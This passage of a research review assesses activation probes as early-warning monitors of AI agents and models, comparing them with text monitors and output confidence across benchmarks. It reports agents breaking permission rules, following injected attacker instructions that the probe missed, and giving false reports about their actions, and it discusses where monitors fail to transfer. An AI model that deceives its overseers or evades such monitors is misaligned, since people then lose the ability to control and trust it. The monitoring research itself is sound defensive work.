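Fayyazi and colleagues used a similar safeguard. Their training data included cases where the agent was authorised to take the same action, so their probe couldn't succeed just by recognising a risky type of action. The probe separated violations from the agent's other actions with an AUROC of 0.985, and from authorised uses of the same action with an AUROC of 0.916. A text classifier did slightly better on the second comparison, at 0.945, because the text states whether the agent has permission.

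To test what the alarm could prevent, they also resumed runs from just before a violation and, when the probe fired, shifted the activations and had the agent rewrite that turn. In Gemma-4, this cut violations at that turn from 41% to 5.5%, but 70% of the prevented violations happened within the next six turns anyway. Checking every action worked better. When the first alarm triggered a rewrite and each later one triggered a request to an approver, violations over the rest of the run fell from 70% to 9%, and the agent still completed its authorised work. In gpt-oss, the same policy only reduced them from 78% to 60%. The approver applied the task's actual permission rules, so part of the benefit came from checking the true state.

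The probe gave no warning when an attacker's instructions appeared to come from the user. Fayyazi and colleagues explain that the agent believed it had permission, and the probe detects that belief. If so, the agent's error about the state would also make a violation probe wrong. But after they refitted the probe on 29 tasks from the new benchmark, it detected when the agent was following an injected instruction, with an AUROC between 0.92 and 0.98. The activations therefore did contain a sign of the violation, and the original probe may have missed it partly because it had not been fitted on such tasks.

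### Predictions before the first word

More encouraging results for very early warnings come from Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*. They trained linear probes on the activations at the last token of the prompt and labelled each prompt by what the model later did. The probes make a prediction only when they are confident enough. To set the threshold q, Ashok and May took a separate set of examples and chose the lowest value for which at least 90% of the confident predictions were right:

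correct predictions with probability ≥ q / all predictions with probability ≥ q ≥ 0.9

One test comes close to predicting constraint violations. Probes predicted whether a model would follow an instruction to answer in exactly three bullet points or in JSON with certain fields. For JSON, the probes made predictions on more than 8% of prompts in two of three datasets and on none in the third. At least 84% of the predictions were right. This accuracy combines predictions of success and failure, so it doesn't show how many of the format errors the probes predicted.

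Other behaviour was easier to predict. The probes made a prediction about whether the model would refuse or answer on 83% of prompts in a set of harmful and harmless requests, and on 44% and 15% of prompts in two sets of questions, some of them unanswerable. More than 90% of these predictions were right. Predictions were less accurate when the model's output was longer.

These results conflict less with those of Fomin, David and LeVi than they seem to, because Ashok and May trained their probe on what the model actually did, not on a contrast between two kinds of prompt, and let it abstain. But whether a model refuses depends largely on whether the request is harmful, so a probe that only detected harmful requests could also predict refusals well. Comparing harmful requests that the model accepts with harmful ones it refuses, as Sinha did for attacks, would remove that shortcut.

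Ashok and May describe their predictions as having a provable error bound, based on a method called conformal prediction. The method uses past examples to build a set of possible labels for each new case, and guarantees that

P(the true label is in the set) ≥ 1 − α

where α is the error rate that the user accepts. The guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that the past and new cases could have come in any order with equal probability. It may fail if users start to make different requests or the developer updates the model.

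Even when this condition holds, the guarantee is an average over all cases, including those where the set is empty and the probe abstains. It doesn't bound the error rate among confident predictions, which is the rate that matters for an alarm. Ashok and May chose q so that those predictions were 90% accurate on the examples used to choose it, but this doesn't guarantee 90% accuracy on new examples. For JSON, the accuracy was 84%.

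In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) give a firmer guarantee for a monitor that stops agents when they seem likely to fail. Its probe checks each of the first six rounds of a run, so false alarms can add up. If two checks each let 98% of successful runs continue, together they let 98% continue if they stop the same runs, but only 96% if they stop different ones. Ruan and colleagues therefore fix all the thresholds first, then test the whole monitor on new runs.

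If a share ρ of successful runs survives all the checks, the chance that n of them all survive is ρⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest share that n successful runs can establish with 95% confidence:

ρ = 0.05^(1/n)

Researchers would need 149 successful runs without a false stop to establish with 95% confidence that a monitor lets at least 98% of such runs continue, and 299 to establish 99%. To establish with the same confidence that it catches at least 99% of violations, they would need 299 violations without a miss. If an agent broke a rule in 2% of its runs, as one model did in the tests by Fayyazi and colleagues, collecting that many violations would take about 15,000 runs.

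In the best case, the monitor cut the text the agents generated by 60.2%, with a target of letting 90% of successful runs finish. In the first round, predictions of failure based on the agents' visible behaviour were barely better than chance, and the probes did much better. This differs from Sinha's result, perhaps because Ruan and colleagues described behaviour with only a few simple measurements, such as output length and the number of error messages, rather than the full text.

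### Warnings from a robot's activations

A monitor that is accurate on failed runs may still raise false alarms the rest of the time. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, 2026) studied OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. In a simulator, covering part of the image with a black rectangle cut the model's success rate from 57% to 17%. Mahato and Ren tested whether a linear probe could recognise the last 15 steps before each failure.

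Within failed runs, the probe separated these steps from earlier ones with an AUROC of 0.972. When the researchers shifted the image instead of covering part of it, the same probe scored only 0.689. Changing the colour caused no failures, so it couldn't test the probe. For comparison, they also measured how much the robot's actions changed when they slightly altered the image, but this score did no better than chance, at 0.496.

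At the threshold set for practical use, the monitor gave an average of 3.32 warnings per run with undisturbed images. Some of these may not be false alarms, because the robot also failed in 43 of 100 undisturbed runs in the main test. The number of warnings also depends on the threshold, which was set so that about 5% of steps in undisturbed runs would exceed it. In a run with hundreds of steps, even a small error rate per step can cause several warnings.

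The 0.972 probably overestimates how well the probe would do in new situations. The training and test runs used the same tasks, starting positions and random seed, so the probe could have learned what a familiar run looks like shortly before it fails. Comparing late steps with earlier ones in the same run also lets the probe use any sign of how far the task has progressed.

### What a probe adds to the model's own confidence

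A language model's output probabilities already indicate its confidence, and anyone who runs the model can read them without a probe. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, tested how much of a probe's signal repeats this information. The probes predicted the model's loss at each token, which is high when the model gave the actual next token a low probability. In the small model GPT-2, the correlation between the probe's score and the loss fell from 0.514 to 0.289 after Carmichael controlled for the highest output probability and the length of the activation vector. Across 14 models, these controls removed 60.3% of the correlation on average.

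The remaining signal varied greatly between models. It was clear in the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama but not in the 3- and 8-billion-parameter versions. Carmichael also reports that a probe that flagged 20% of cases caught about one in eight of the confident errors missed by a monitor based on output confidence. But flagging 20% of cases at random would catch about one in five of those errors, so this figure alone doesn't show that the probe is useful.

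These results concern ordinary word prediction, not violations, but results on the binding task are similar. Ravulapalli and colleagues tried to detect the model's wrong answers using a probe's confidence in its own reading. This improved AUROC by only 0.003 over the model's confidence, measured as the gap between its two highest answer scores.

Their disagreement score did better. It equals the probe's confidence when the probe and the model give the same answer, and minus that confidence when they differ:

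c = +(probe confidence) if the answers match
c = −(probe confidence) if they differ

A low value of the score c is a warning of a possible violation. Across 16 models, c improved AUROC by 0.079 over the model's confidence (95% interval 0.036 to 0.126). It helped because a probe's high confidence is reassuring only when the probe's prediction agrees with the model's output.

Its advantage over predictive entropy is unclear. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible answers:

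H = −Σ p(a) log p(a)

Entropy is zero when one answer has all the probability and highest when all answers are equally likely. The disagreement score beat entropy by 0.025 on average, but the interval runs from −0.025 to 0.078, so the true difference could be zero or as large as the gain over confidence. This comparison matters most in practice because entropy requires no probe or labelled examples.

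Monitors that read text are another strong alternative to those that probe internal states. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (Guan, Chen and Pan, 2026) compared both kinds on harmful and harmless responses by Qwen2.5-32B. On complete responses, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.982 and the best text monitor 0.996. The next table shows how two of the monitors did while the model was still writing.

| Monitor | Harmful responses caught | Typical point of the first alarm | Harmless responses flagged |
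|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, combining recent tokens | 91.3% | 14% of the way through | 1.7% |
| Qwen3Guard, a text monitor | 94.8% | 3% of the way through | 5.8% |

The text monitor caught slightly more violations and caught them sooner, but it also raised more false alarms. An alarm 3% of the way through a response probably depends a lot on the prompt.

The clearest advantage of probes is that they need little computation. In the agent tests by Fayyazi and colleagues, reading the probe took about a hundred-millionth of the computation of the agent's own turn, while a language model monitoring the agent's reasoning took 4 to 64 times as much as the turn. A developer could therefore run a probe on every action and reserve checks that need more computation for the actions it flags. Probes may also help when the agent's text is misleading. In tests where agents were told to keep permissions out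 of their reasoning, a probe predicted false reports about their actions with an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.65 for the language model monitor.

### New tasks and updated models

A probe's accuracy can drop sharply on new data, even when the task seems the same. Chrabąszcz and colleagues trained probes to predict harmful responses on one dataset and tested them on another. The AUROC on the second dataset was between 0.72 and 0.88 for five models, but only 0.31 and 0.46 for the two Gemma-4 models. The probes for those two models tended to rank harmless responses as more dangerous than harmful ones.

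The probe that is most accurate on familiar data may not transfer best. Sinha's best probe fell from 0.853 on familiar data to 0.572 on new types of attack and 0.684 on a new set of tasks. A simpler probe, which only compares each case with the average safe and unsafe case, scored 0.763 on familiar data, 0.756 on the new attacks and 0.837 on the new tasks. The 0.837 score is based on only 15 unsafe cases.

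Some probes did carry over to new conditions. Fayyazi and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.81 on categories of rule missing from the training data. In the binding task, Ravulapalli and colleagues changed the vocabulary, the style of the distracting text and its amount, one at a time, and the disagreement score still outperformed the model's confidence in all six models tested. When they made two changes at once, it did so in five of the six.

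An alarm threshold may need adjusting even when the probe still ranks cases well. Guan and colleagues set thresholds to flag 1% of harmless responses in one dataset, but on the test data the four probes flagged between 2.5% and 6.8%. When violations are rare, an increase of that size could multiply false alarms several times with little change in AUROC.

There is less evidence about updates to the model itself. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned their model to give wrong answers to questions about Spanish texts, then applied the probes from before the update. The model no longer gave any correct answers. The probes still decoded many of the facts, but the share of texts for which they decoded all six correctly fell from 26% to 9%. A rule check built on these probes would therefore have become less reliable after the update.

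Guan and colleagues tested a more ordinary update, fine-tuning on harmless data. This weakened the safety training of Qwen2.5-14B, and attempts to make the model comply with harmful requests then succeeded 50.0% of the time on average. When they replayed the responses and blocked those that a probe flagged, the rate fell to 4.2%, while refusals of harmless requests rose slightly.

Longer training can also remove the signal a probe needs. Carmichael followed two models from the Pythia family during their original training. At the earliest point measured, both had a signal of prediction quality that a probe could read and that output confidence didn't capture. One model still had this signal at the end, but the other had lost most of it even though its predictions kept improving. A developer who updates a model would therefore need to retest the probe on labelled violations from the new version,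 even if that version performs better.
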